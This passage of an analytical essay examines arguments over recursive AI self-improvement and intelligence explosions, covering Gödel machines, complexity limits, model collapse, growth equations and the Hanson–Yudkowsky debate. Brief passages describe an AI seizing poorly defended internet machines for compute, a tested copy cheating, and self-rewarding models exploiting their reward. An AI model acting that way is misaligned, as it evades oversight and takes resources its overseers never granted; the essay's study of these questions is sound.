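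Yampolskiy raised the theorem as a problem for an AI that searches through all possible programs for a better version of itself. He accepted that people can avoid the problem by designing programs for a specific purpose, and an AI could do the same. It doesn't need to classify every program, because its checker can return "better", "not better" or "don't know", and the AI can discard any program marked "don't know".

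For example, an AI can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one after proving that the new routine always stops and puts the items in order. It can also use a time limit to test whether a program solves at least 90 of 100 problems within an hour each, by running the program for at most 100 hours and counting the problems it solves. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the test covers only a finite number of steps.

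The AI will miss some good rewrites because it can't check them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any good rewrites are easy to check, but it gives no reason to think they are all hard to check. Human programmers face the same limit and still improve programs.

### Proof before every rewrite

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that follows an especially strict version of this policy. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It works as follows:

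1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for solving problems, which may be poor, and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its designers supply axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the cost of each computation, and whatever they know about its environment. They also define its utility, or what counts as success.
3. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that running it immediately would yield higher utility than leaving the code alone.
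4. If the searcher finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite.

Utility is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the machine's last step, and E means the expected value. If the machine controls a robot, the axioms might include a rule that reduces the reward whenever the robot hits an obstacle.

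A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof searcher that finds its rewrites. In Goertzel's design, by contrast, a fixed metaprogram does all the searching. If a rewrite makes the proof searcher faster, a Gödel machine can find its next rewrite sooner, which is strong self-improvement by LOGI's definition.

Before the machine rewrites itself, it must also prove that doing so now is better than continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose one rewrite would double its speed but prevent it from finding another that would make it ten times faster. If waiting would bring more reward overall, the machine can't prove that it should accept the first rewrite, provided its axioms are true. Schmidhuber therefore called its self-changes globally optimal. They are optimal only relative to its axioms, its definition of utility and its resources, so the machine won't necessarily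 become very intelligent.

The main drawback is the time it takes to find a proof. A simple search program tries every proof in order of length, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A useful proof about a real program would probably be much longer than 100 bits.

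Schmidhuber reduced the amount of computation required by searching for short programs that write proofs. A 40-bit program might produce a very long proof by repeating a simple pattern, and a searcher that could test a billion such programs a second would test them all in about 18 minutes. This helps only if the proof has a pattern that a short program can exploit.

He also showed that his search method is optimal up to constant factors, but a constant can be too large for any machine to handle. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he acknowledged that an earlier general problem solver, which couldn't rewrite itself, had a fixed overhead that "may be huge". A Gödel machine could start with that solver and rewrite it to reduce the overhead, but it would first have to prove that the change was worthwhile.

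A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, including some that would help. It also faces the Löbian obstacle if approving a new proof searcher requires it to trust everything the new searcher might prove. Schmidhuber did not think people should worry about improvements that have no proof, because humans couldn't do much with them either. But engineers constantly adopt changes because they work well in tests, without proving them useful. Whether a change will help in the real world usually depends on facts that nobody can state as reliable axioms.

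Schmidhuber's design still shows that self-improvement isn't contradictory. A program can examine all of its own code, prove that a change would help, and replace even the part that found the proof. If its initial code contained an obvious waste of time, such as the empty loop, the proof that removing it would help might be fairly short. But the design doesn't show that such a machine would find improvements to its intelligence in any reasonable time.

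### Can a program create information?

On 15 June 2008, Mahoney asked SL4 for a model of recursive self-improvement and listed arguments for and against its possibility. In favour, he noted that a human brain can learn about a billion bits of knowledge, although its genetic instructions contain only about ten million. He concluded that people might be able to understand their own code. Against it, he wrote that "a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity."

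The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no shorter way to describe them than to list them. A program that receives no input can produce only what was already implicit in its code, so it seems unable to give a successor any information that it did not itself contain.

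A week later, Peter de Blanc showed on the list that Mahoney's statement is not strictly true. He imagined a machine that makes a copy of itself with a model number one higher than its own, and whose copies do the same. This series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be no more complex than the first. At some point, a machine no more complex than the first must therefore produce a copy that is more complex than the first.

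But the gain is tiny. The first machine and the number *n* are enough to describe the *n*th machine, since anybody can run the first and wait for the *n*th to appear. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits. According to Yampolskiy, Mahoney later proved a similar limit for any sequence of programs in which each writes an improved successor, and this suggested that such programs could gain very little knowledge. A program that rewrote itself every second for a day would produce 86,400 versions, a number that takes 17 bits to write. In the same time, a sensor delivering a million bits a second could provide up to 86 billion bits.

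Self-improvement would be almost impossible for a closed program if becoming more intelligent required much more algorithmic complexity. Thomas McCabe, who replied to de Blanc on SL4, thought it didn't. He argued that a billion personal computers don't have enormously more algorithmic complexity than one, but can do far more.

Yudkowsky developed this reply in *Complexity and Intelligence*. Random changes to a program rapidly increase its complexity without making it smarter. A complete universe might have a complexity of only 500 bits, the length of its physical laws. A single planet in it would have far more, because a program that printed only that planet would also have to specify the planet's location.

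A program can become more capable without gaining much information. Suppose program *A* tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number above 1, at a million divisions a second. Testing a prime near one trillion takes more than 11 days. *A* also has a routine that tries changes to its own code and looks for proofs that the changes won't affect its answers.

The routine discovers that *A* can stop at the square root of the number, because two factors larger than that would multiply to more than the number itself. The new version, *B*, needs only a million divisions and takes one second. Running *A* produces *B*, so the complexity of *B* is at most a few bits more than that of *A*. But in one second, *A* can confirm primes only up to about a million, while *B* can confirm them up to about a trillion.

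*B* is better at testing numbers but no better at improving itself. But if the routine also finds a way to check 10,000 possible changes an hour instead of 1,000, an improvement that takes 50,000 attempts to find will take five hours instead of 50. The routine will then be better at finding improvements, again with almost no new information.

The same example answers a proof by contradiction in Yampolskiy. According to the proof, if a program can't solve a problem but then modifies itself and solves it, the modification was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. This is true if "can solve" means "would solve eventually", but by that definition a child who will one day learn calculus can already do calculus. If there is a deadline, a program can go from being unable to solve a problem to being able to. Yudkowsky compared the assumption that a creator must be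 as smart as its creation to saying that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist".

Another version of the objection uses Turing's result about programs that run forever. A program can correctly predict whether every program up to a given size will stop only if that size isn't much greater than its own complexity. A closed program therefore can't exceed a fixed limit. Yudkowsky accepted the limit but thought it was far too high to matter. He said he would be astonished if any program with 500 internal states could make such predictions for all programs with up to 50 states. A program far below its limit can improve a great deal without raising it.

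One of Yudkowsky's examples was a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which vast civilisations evolve. The program has very low complexity, but the civilisations would be extremely good at mathematics, so low complexity doesn't imply low ability. However, the example assumes unlimited memory and time. A closed program on a real computer can improve only as far as its hardware allows, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he mentioned a mind running on a laptop.

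Some knowledge also has to come from outside. A program with no relevant data can't work out the side effects of a new drug just by thinking. In September 2008, Mahoney proposed restricting the term "recursive self-improvement" to processes that use no information unavailable at the start. His definition would include books on how to write books, but exclude machine learning and human education. His information limit applies to such processes, but LOGI's definition doesn't require a seed AI to do without outside information, so an AI that runs an experiment and uses the results to improve its learning algorithm is still strongly self-improving.

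### Testing something smarter

An AI that can write a better version of itself still has to recognise that the new version is better. Mahoney pointed out that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200, and argued that an agent that could reliably test a more intelligent one would already be that intelligent.

People have already written programs that surpass them in a particular skill. In *Building Something Smarter* (2 November 2008), Yudkowsky argued that this is not paradoxical. A programmer who stored her own choice of move for every chess position would get a program that played only as well as she did. But she can instead write a program that searches for winning moves. She can't predict its moves, but she knows what winning is, and she can tell that the program is better than she is when it beats her.

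Mahoney had considered something similar on SL4 five days after his original question. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the two 1,000-digit prime numbers that someone has multiplied together is very hard, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication. A computer can also check a formal proof that it could never have found. An agent could therefore test a modified copy of itself with such problems, or play chess against it, and let only the winner survive.

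Mahoney found several faults in his own suggestion. The copy might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen. Chess would stop being a useful test once both players could play it perfectly. Factoring could be made harder by using larger numbers, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because many have tried and failed, so an agent that succeeds has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than they are. Mahoney also thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

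The lack of proof is less serious than he thought. An agent can test whether its copy is better than itself by giving both the same problems and the same amount of time, and seeing which solves more. The problems don't have to be hard for everyone. The agent can also generate hard problems without being able to solve them, such as factoring a number it made by multiplying two large primes.

A harder problem is that success on a test may not mean greater intelligence. Yampolskiy noted that most changes bring gains in some areas and losses in others, so it is unclear whether a program that plays better chess but worse poker has improved. He also cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who raised the possibility that none of the abilities people want to increase correlates with the ability to design better software. A self-improving AI could test that ability directly by having each version improve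 a third program and measuring the result. But such tests are slow, and the versions might become good at improving only the kinds of program used in the tests.

Small improvements are also hard to distinguish from luck. If an AI solves 50 per cent of a large class of problems and its copy solves 52 per cent, the AI must try each version on about 5,000 problems to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. An AI that accepts changes on weaker evidence will adopt some that make it worse. Yampolskiy worried that small errors could build up over many generations until they damaged the program's ability to judge its successors. Repeated testing on new problems would reduce this danger but would take more time.

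### Training on its own output

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that training language models on text they have generated doesn't by itself improve them. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. A successor that learns only to match those probabilities will, if perfectly trained, be identical to the original model.

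A successor trained on a limited sample of a model's answers may be worse than the model. Suppose the model uses a rare but correct method in 1 per cent of its answers, and the successor learns from 200 answers. There is about a 13 per cent chance that none of the 200 uses the method. A successor that matched the sample exactly would then never use it, and neither would any later generation that learned only from its predecessor. Researchers call this kind of gradual loss "model collapse".

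Outside data can prevent it, and Zenil and colleagues analyse how much is necessary. In their simple model, each generation mixes its predecessor's probabilities with those of an accurate outside source. If *α* is the weight of the outside source in each generation, the share of the original error that remains after *t* generations is

*β* = (1 − *α*₀)(1 − *α*₁) … (1 − *α*ₜ₋₁)

If *α* is always zero, the error never shrinks. If the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the error is left after 99 generations, by which time the outside source's weight has also fallen to 1 per cent. But if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half the error remains forever. The outside source can therefore still correct the model completely if its influence shrinks with each generation, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast.

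The argument assumes that the successor learns to imitate and has no independent way to tell good outputs from bad. It does not cover an AI that writes programs and keeps those that pass a test, even if no person takes part. Zenil and colleagues name proof checkers, experiments and engineering measurements as suitable tests. They want future systems to build and test explicit models such as programs, equations and causal explanations, and they allow that a neural network might do this. They say their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They class two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, as combining neural networks with symbolic computation, and consider them better, though still limited, candidates for building such models.

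Models can also learn from their own best answers. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a theory that this works mainly by "sharpening", which makes a model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce occasionally. For example, a model might answer a question many times and then learn to give its most common answer. Training will make it correct more often if 40 per cent of its answers are correct and no wrong answer is as common. But if only 30 per cent are correct and 45 per cent give the same wrong answer, training will reinforce the mistake.

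Sharpening can make a model much more reliable, but it can't by itself teach the model an answer that it would never produce. Experiments in the survey suggest that the improvement doesn't continue indefinitely. In one, models that rewarded themselves by majority vote improved at first, then learned to exploit the reward, and their performance suddenly collapsed. In another, models improved but levelled off below models that learned from correct answers supplied from outside. These experiments tested particular training methods, so they don't establish a limit for every system that generates its own data.

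Researchers disagree about how dangerous self-generated data is. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says that model collapse affects larger models too, and that even a very small proportion of generated text can trigger it. But Zenil and colleagues conclude that the proportion alone can't determine the outcome, because it also matters whether generated text replaces the original data or adds to it, and whether anything corrects the errors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also reports that models often fail to correct their own mistakes and can't reliably predict how changes to their structure will affect their performance. That is a serious weakness in a program meant to improve itself, but an AI that can't predict the effect of a change can still try the change on a copy of itself and measure the result.

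## Would each gain bring further gains, or would they run out?

An AI that finds one real improvement to itself may never find another. When Yudkowsky answered Hanson on the Extropians list in September 1998, he treated this as the main uncertainty about a seed AI. He wrote that each increase in intelligence yields an increase in efficiency, and that this increase "can sustain the reaction, or it doesn't." He thought an even balance between these two outcomes was unlikely, so he expected sudden leaps separated by bottlenecks. He expected slow, steady progress only while people were improving the program or adding computers. He said that all existing AI programs progressed this way, but that positive feedback turns even smooth curves into sharp ones.

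Ten years later he went further, arguing that a process that improves itself should either "flatline", meaning it soon stops improving, or "FOOM". He used "FOOM", which imitates the sound of an explosion, for an AI that becomes far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, part of a series that republished his posts for discussion, the original post appeared on 1 December 2008. In it, he compared steady progress over years to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole, because the returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

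### How far a chain of gains can go

When Yudkowsky explained why Engelbart's tools had not taken off, he used *k* for the further improvements that each improvement leads to. Suppose *k* is the same in every round and the first gain counts as one unit. The next gain is then *k* units, the one after that is *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

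A *k* of 0.5 gives a total of 2 units, and a *k* of 0.9 gives 10. If *k* is 1, every round adds another unit and the total has no limit. If *k* is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the first fifty add up to about 1,160 units.

Small differences in *k* therefore matter a great deal when *k* is near 1, as Yudkowsky thought. But gains that eventually run out can still add up to a large improvement. If an AI's first improvement makes it 5 per cent better and *k* is 0.99, it ends up six times as capable as it was at the start. That might be enough to change the world, even though it would count as a flatline in Yudkowsky's terms.

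*k* is also unlikely to stay the same. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and falls by 0.1 each round because the AI makes the easiest improvements first. The first few rounds would look like the start of an explosion, but the gains grow for only five rounds, level off and then shrink, for a total of about 27 units.

### How fast it can go

The sum above leaves out time. A round might take a second or a decade. To include time, let *I* be the AI's intelligence and assume that it improves at a rate that depends on some power of *I*:

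d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*

If *r* is 1, an AI that becomes twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If *r* is 0.5, it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and if *r* is 2, it improves four times as fast.

Each case has a simple solution if *I* starts at 1. For *r* = 0.5, dividing both sides by √*I* and integrating gives 2√*I* − 2 = *t*, so *I* = (1 + *t*/2)², which is quadratic growth. For *r* = 1, the same method gives ln *I* = *t*, so *I* = e^*t*, which is exponential growth. For *r* = 2, it gives 1 − 1/*I* = *t*, so *I* = 1/(1 − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t* = 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

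| *r* | Solution | *I* at *t* = 0.5 | *I* at *t* = 0.9 | *I* at *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2*t*) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | (1 + *t*/2)² | 1.6 | 2.1 | 36 |
| 1 | e^*t* | 1.6 | 2.5 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*) | 2 | 10 | None, since *I* is infinite at *t* = 1 |

For any *r* above 1, intelligence becomes infinite at *t* = 1/(*r* − 1), so an *r* of 1.1 postpones this to *t* = 10. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Yudkowsky accepted that physics limits intelligence, but he thought the limits were too far above the human level to affect his prediction.

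For every *r* between 0 and 1 in the table, the AI keeps improving without either stopping or exploding, which does not support the idea of a narrow keyhole. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky said that a process with "sublinear returns" becomes slower when it acts on itself. But his own method replaces *y* = *F*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). If *F* is a square root, the original process grows as √*t*, while the new one grows much faster, eventually as *t*².

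His claim makes more sense if it is about human timescales. He said an AI would probably be either so slow that people would consider it stuck or too fast for them to keep up with. He compared this to temperature, since most of the universe is much too hot or too cold for people. But an AI's speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. One commenter pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI and still make its parts for some time afterwards, so its progress would begin on a human timescale.

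### The argument from history

Yudkowsky also supported his claim with history. Brains had improved at a steady or increasing rate while natural selection stayed constant, and knowledge had grown exponentially or faster while brains stayed constant. He thought it would be strange if progress were still as gradual once knowledge could be used to improve brains.

The equation for the growth of culture, d*C*/d*t* = *I* × *C*, shows why this is a serious argument. With constant intelligence *I*, the content *C* already grows exponentially. If better content also makes the improver slightly more intelligent, so that *I* grows as *C*^0.1, the equation becomes d*C*/d*t* = *C*^1.1. Even very weak feedback would therefore make *C* infinite in a finite time.

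But this wrongly assumes that constant human effort produced exponential growth. The number of people and the resources they devoted to research also grew. In a comment on the 2008 post, Goetz argued that someone who keeps working on one subject gets only logarithmic returns. He believed that companies had needed exponentially more capital to keep Moore's Law going. If so, some of the growth that Yudkowsky credited to knowledge came from additional resources, which a seed AI would also have to obtain.

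Logarithmic returns would nearly stop self-improvement. Suppose each further unit of intelligence takes ten times as much work as the last, while the AI works at a speed proportional to its intelligence. If it goes from 1 to 2 in a year, going from 2 to 3 takes five years, from 3 to 4 takes 33, and from 4 to 5 takes 250. The AI gets faster at every stage, but the work grows more quickly than its speed.

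Yudkowsky thought that returns like these were typical of searches without insight. Michael Vassar, another commenter, had observed that chess programs need exponentially more computing speed to rise in rank, while people seem to rise roughly in proportion to their practice. Yudkowsky's explanation was that the programs searched through possible moves, while people learned the regularities of the game. He thought a seed AI that understood its own design would be like the people. This is a good reason not to apply the returns of brute-force search to every AI, but it doesn't show that AI design has enough regularities for an AI to keep finding them.

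### Is intelligence too hard to find?

In his 2006 letter to SL4, Baum suggested that finding the software for intelligence is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The standard example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Every known method that always finds the shortest route can take impractically long when there are many cities. Baum thought people had made progress on intelligence only because millions or billions of brains contributed small improvements. If so, a single AI might be unable to get far by itself.

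Yudkowsky agreed that the best possible intelligence is NP-hard to find and probably impossible to compute, but he denied that this applies to finding a better intelligence than the last. He estimated that evolution had tried about 10^44 candidates. That many would cover every combination of only 146 yes-or-no choices, far fewer than a brain requires. If even moderate intelligence were this hard to find, every animal before humans should have had none, and evolution would have found the human brain only by luck.

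Yudkowsky's main evidence was the pace of human evolution. If each step towards intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, each should have taken evolution many more generations than the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. A human brain also doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's, or a hundred times as much computing power.

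Yudkowsky also overstated his case when he told Baum that small improvements don't add up in NP-hard problems because fixing one part breaks another. Finding the shortest route through many cities is NP-hard, but if two legs of a route cross on a flat map, uncrossing them always shortens it, and a computer can find a good route by doing this repeatedly. So Baum's small improvements can add up even in an NP-hard problem. The example still supports Yudkowsky's main conclusion, since good solutions can be easy to find even if the best one isn't.

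Yudkowsky relayed a caveat from Justin Corwin that intelligence could still turn out to be NP-hard later on, since evolution might have started with designs so poor that large improvements were easy to find. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would still make an enormous leap beyond evolved intelligence before it reached the hard part. He may be right, but the fossil record stops at humans, so it can't show how many large improvements remain beyond human intelligence.

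There is also a selection effect, because only a species that became intelligent can ask how hard it was. One commenter suggested that conditions might have favoured intelligence temporarily, in which case the rapid rise of humans would be weak evidence about evolution in general. Vassar replied that such luck should be spread over the whole history of life, rather than speeding up only the last part.

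### Would one project get ahead?

Most of Yudkowsky's critics doubted that an AI would improve quickly, whereas Hanson mainly doubted that the improvement would be local. He could imagine the whole economy growing much faster, but not one project getting far ahead of everyone else. His 2008 posts are in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson described progress as a network of tools that help people improve other tools. Sometimes the links form a short, strong loop, and a group of tools improves very quickly for a while, which he called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart's team seemed to have ideal conditions for a storm and still didn't become radically more productive.

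Hanson then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead is larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many minor ones. It is smaller if competitors buy inputs from one another or can learn what the others are doing. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but no group of farmers or manufacturers did anything similar. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become easier to copy.

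Hanson thought AI would be like farming and industry in this respect. A project that needed thousands of small improvements would have to make them all itself or get them from others, in which case its competitors could get them too. He did not believe that a single insight into the architecture of minds would be important enough to change this.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list but made additions, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AIs would build on their successes any more than teams of people with tools would.

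Yudkowsky also doubted that a large community was the best way to produce many small insights. He thought people use large groups because they can't build a human with a larger brain. Scientists have to exchange ideas in words, which carry much less information than the connections inside a brain. A single mind that had read every paper in a field could connect their contents directly. He also thought ten thousand researchers could not do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

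As for a crucial insight, Yudkowsky expected a sudden change when an AI could understand AI theory as well as human researchers do. He meant an AI that could rewrite both its own code and *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. A commenter replied that people who built such an AI one skill at a time might have years or decades of warning.

An AI might also overcome a bottleneck by getting more computers. Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power, either by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet or by renting machines legally. Even if this made the AI only ten times as fast, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement would also apply to far more hardware, which could raise *k* from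 below 1 to above 1.

Five years is still much longer than the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's definition of FOOM. The example shows how a slow process could become a fast one, but it relies on computers that other people built. It also assumes that nobody takes them back and that no competitor has rented them first. Hanson's historical cases are better evidence about projects that need the rest of the economy than about a project that could replace most of the economy's researchers with its own software, which nobody had done.

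### The engineers on their own chips

The simplest version of an explosion is Yudkowsky's example of engineers who run on the chips they design. Each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the one before:

18 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 36 months

The equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives a different total from the verbal version. If chip speed doubles every 18 months of the engineers' own time *y*, and *t* is calendar time, then d*y*/d*t* = 2^(*y*/18), and *y* becomes infinite after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The totals differ because the engineers in the equation speed up continuously, finishing the first doubling in 13 months, while those in the verbal version have to wait for a new generation of chips before they speed up.

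Yudkowsky used the example to show that a bottleneck might cause only a short delay. If chip design reached a problem that took ten years of work to solve, but the engineers were already running 64 times as fast as at the start, outsiders would see a delay of less than two months. This assumes that all the work speeds up, including robots and experiments, but a chemical process that takes ten years would still take ten years if it couldn't be sped up.

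A commenter called Jed, who had run an AI laboratory in Intel's process engineering area, disputed Yudkowsky's guess that real chip designers depend little on the speed of their computers. Jed said that progress depended heavily on simulations of chip physics and sped up roughly in proportion to computing power. He estimated that a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea the work depended so much on simulations.

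Jed's correction suggests that chip-making already had stronger feedback than Yudkowsky supposed. But Jed said that developing a new manufacturing process requires many physical experiments, and that much of this work would not go faster. If design and experiments each took nine months of an 18-month cycle, instant design would only halve the cycle. To shorten it further, the engineers would need faster experiments, which running their minds on better chips would not provide.

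### What would someone have to measure?

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to replace this kind of argument with better economics. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identified the main question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further a system improves when it uses its improved intelligence to improve itself again. The investment could be more or faster computers, or better algorithms, and the return would be mental work that produced larger, faster or better-designed minds.

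Yudkowsky proposed that people on every side write down their assumed returns as curves, and then state which curves history rules out. Anyone who believes in steeply diminishing returns would have to explain the evolution of the human brain, while those who believe in increasing returns would have to explain why faster computers had not already led to explosive progress in computing. He considered the subject an open problem and hoped that economists would take it up.

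The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. In *New report*, the post that announced the 2013 work, Yudkowsky interpreted this as a sign that extra brain tissue had become more valuable, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. A larger brain uses more energy, so evolution would have stopped enlarging it if the extra tissue had not been worth that energy. The growth doesn't show how much more intelligent a brain becomes when it triples in size.

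Economists already had some of the equations he needed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reviews recent models that adapt a theory of economic growth published by Charles Jones in 1995. The models describe AI systems that can do research as well as people, and *A* stands for how efficiently they use computing power:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

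Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant for productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* increases. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, the amount of labour is proportional to *A*. Substituting this for *L* gives the same power law as before, with

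*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

The model therefore predicts an explosion if *λ* is greater than *β*. With invented figures, a *λ* of 0.5 and a *β* of 0.3 make *r* equal to 1.2, and *A* becomes infinite in finite time. If *β* is 0.7, *r* is 0.8, and *A* eventually grows as the fifth power of time. This is a clear version of the measurement Yudkowsky asked for, but it concerns efficiency, and an AI that did the same work with fewer computers would not necessarily have better ideas.

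Measuring intelligence itself is harder because researchers have to choose a scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the odds have improved exponentially. In the same way, if *I* grows exponentially and its *r* is 1, then for the same AI *J* = ln *I* grows linearly and its *r* is 0. Ord points out that taking a logarithm doesn't remove growth to infinity, because the logarithm also goes to infinity. On other scales, the infinity can be misleading. The average time between a machine's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making them, though its reliability has only reached 100 per cent.

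### How short can a cycle get?

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish designing, training or testing a new version before it can use it. Ord therefore models improvement as separate cycles and tracks how long each one takes. He shows that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit.

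If cycles stay long, even enormous gains can't make an AI's capability infinite in a finite time. Suppose capability *A* starts at 1 and increases by *A*² in each one-year cycle. It rises to 2 after the first year, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. *A* grows extremely fast but is finite every year. Under the continuous equation with *r* = 2, which has the same rule for gains, *A* reaches infinity after one year because the AI uses every tiny gain immediately.

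The cycles must also shrink quickly enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first million take about 14 years, but their total length has no limit, so the AI never completes infinitely many. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all of them fit into two years. Growth can then reach infinity even if each cycle adds the same small amount.

The engineers who run on their own chips meet both conditions because each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord finds nearly the same example in a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In that example, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and reach infinity after four years. But Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that anyone could make the cycles arbitrarily short. Even very fast engineers would have to manufacture the new chips before running on them.

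Suppose nobody can produce a new generation of chips in less than a month. The doublings then take 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 months, followed by one month each. After 36 months, when the original example reaches infinity, the chips are only 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 262,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum removes the infinity, but the growth would still look like an explosion to people outside.

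If each doubling took at least six months, the engineers would complete 17 doublings in ten years, compared with six at the ordinary pace. Chips would become about 131,000 times as fast instead of 64 times, and people could watch it happen year by year. This outcome falls between a flatline and a FOOM. It requires only some step that the engineers can't shorten below a few months, rather than returns that diminish at exactly the right rate.

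Yudkowsky's keyhole is therefore much wider than he thought if AI research has steps of this kind. Ord's examples of cycles range from decades for a new chip-making technology to months for training a better model and seconds for rewriting the software around a model. The shortest cycles improve only a small part of the whole system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, similarly points out in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that experiments and training runs take time. It reports that few people now consider an overnight explosion plausible, though it thinks an explosion could still happen over months.

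Ord considers it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI systems replaced human researchers and shortened the cycles, then continue at a high but steady exponential rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally slow down near some limit. Early measurements could not reveal where the limit was. If an AI's capabilities grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, they would multiply by about 310 in the first year but never reach infinity. The first few months might still look like the start of growth to infinity.

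The result is also little reason to worry less about speed. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed then stayed the same, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

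## Do today's AI systems improve themselves in the strong sense?

AI systems now write most of the new code at at least one of the companies that build them, so people can apply Yudkowsky's 2002 definition to real cases. A system improves itself in the strong sense if its changes increase the intelligence of whatever finds them. To decide whether a real system does this, one has to know what improves, what stays fixed and who chooses the goals. Today's systems look very different from the seed AI that Yudkowsky planned.

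### From seed AI to deep learning

Capable AI came from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, rather than from programs that people wrote part by part. By the early 2020s, some people who discussed AI safety had concluded that Yudkowsky's version of self-improvement mattered little for such systems, because a network can't easily redesign its own weights. A network might train a better successor, but training a leading model can cost tens of millions to billions of dollars. If every round costs that much, self-improvement can't speed up as easily as it could in a program that edits itself in seconds.

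The "codic cortex" did not appear either, and language models use the same programming languages and tools as people. Critics also saw AI improving at programming about as fast as at other work, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to excel at programming first. This last observation is less accurate now, because AI systems have since advanced much further in programming than in deciding what research to do.

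Some people who shared Yudkowsky's outlook replied that the important part of his argument had always been the conclusion that a sufficiently intelligent AI would quickly far surpass people, not the idea of seed AI. They argued that an AI might do this without rewriting itself, just as humans overtook chimpanzees without redesigning their own brains. One of them conceded that the early arguments had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with other points at which abilities might suddenly increase.

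Yudkowsky had drawn a similar lesson from AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. Most of his case against Hanson had concerned self-improvement, but computer Go had gone from below professional level to far above it in about two years without it. The example is less informative about research, because a Go program can determine who won almost instantly, while a research result may take months to check.

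The reply also leaves a gap, because Yudkowsky had called recursive self-improvement the biggest reason to expect a hard takeoff, though not the only one. Someone who decides that neural networks are unlikely to improve themselves this way should therefore become less confident of a hard takeoff, unless they have another reason that is about as strong.

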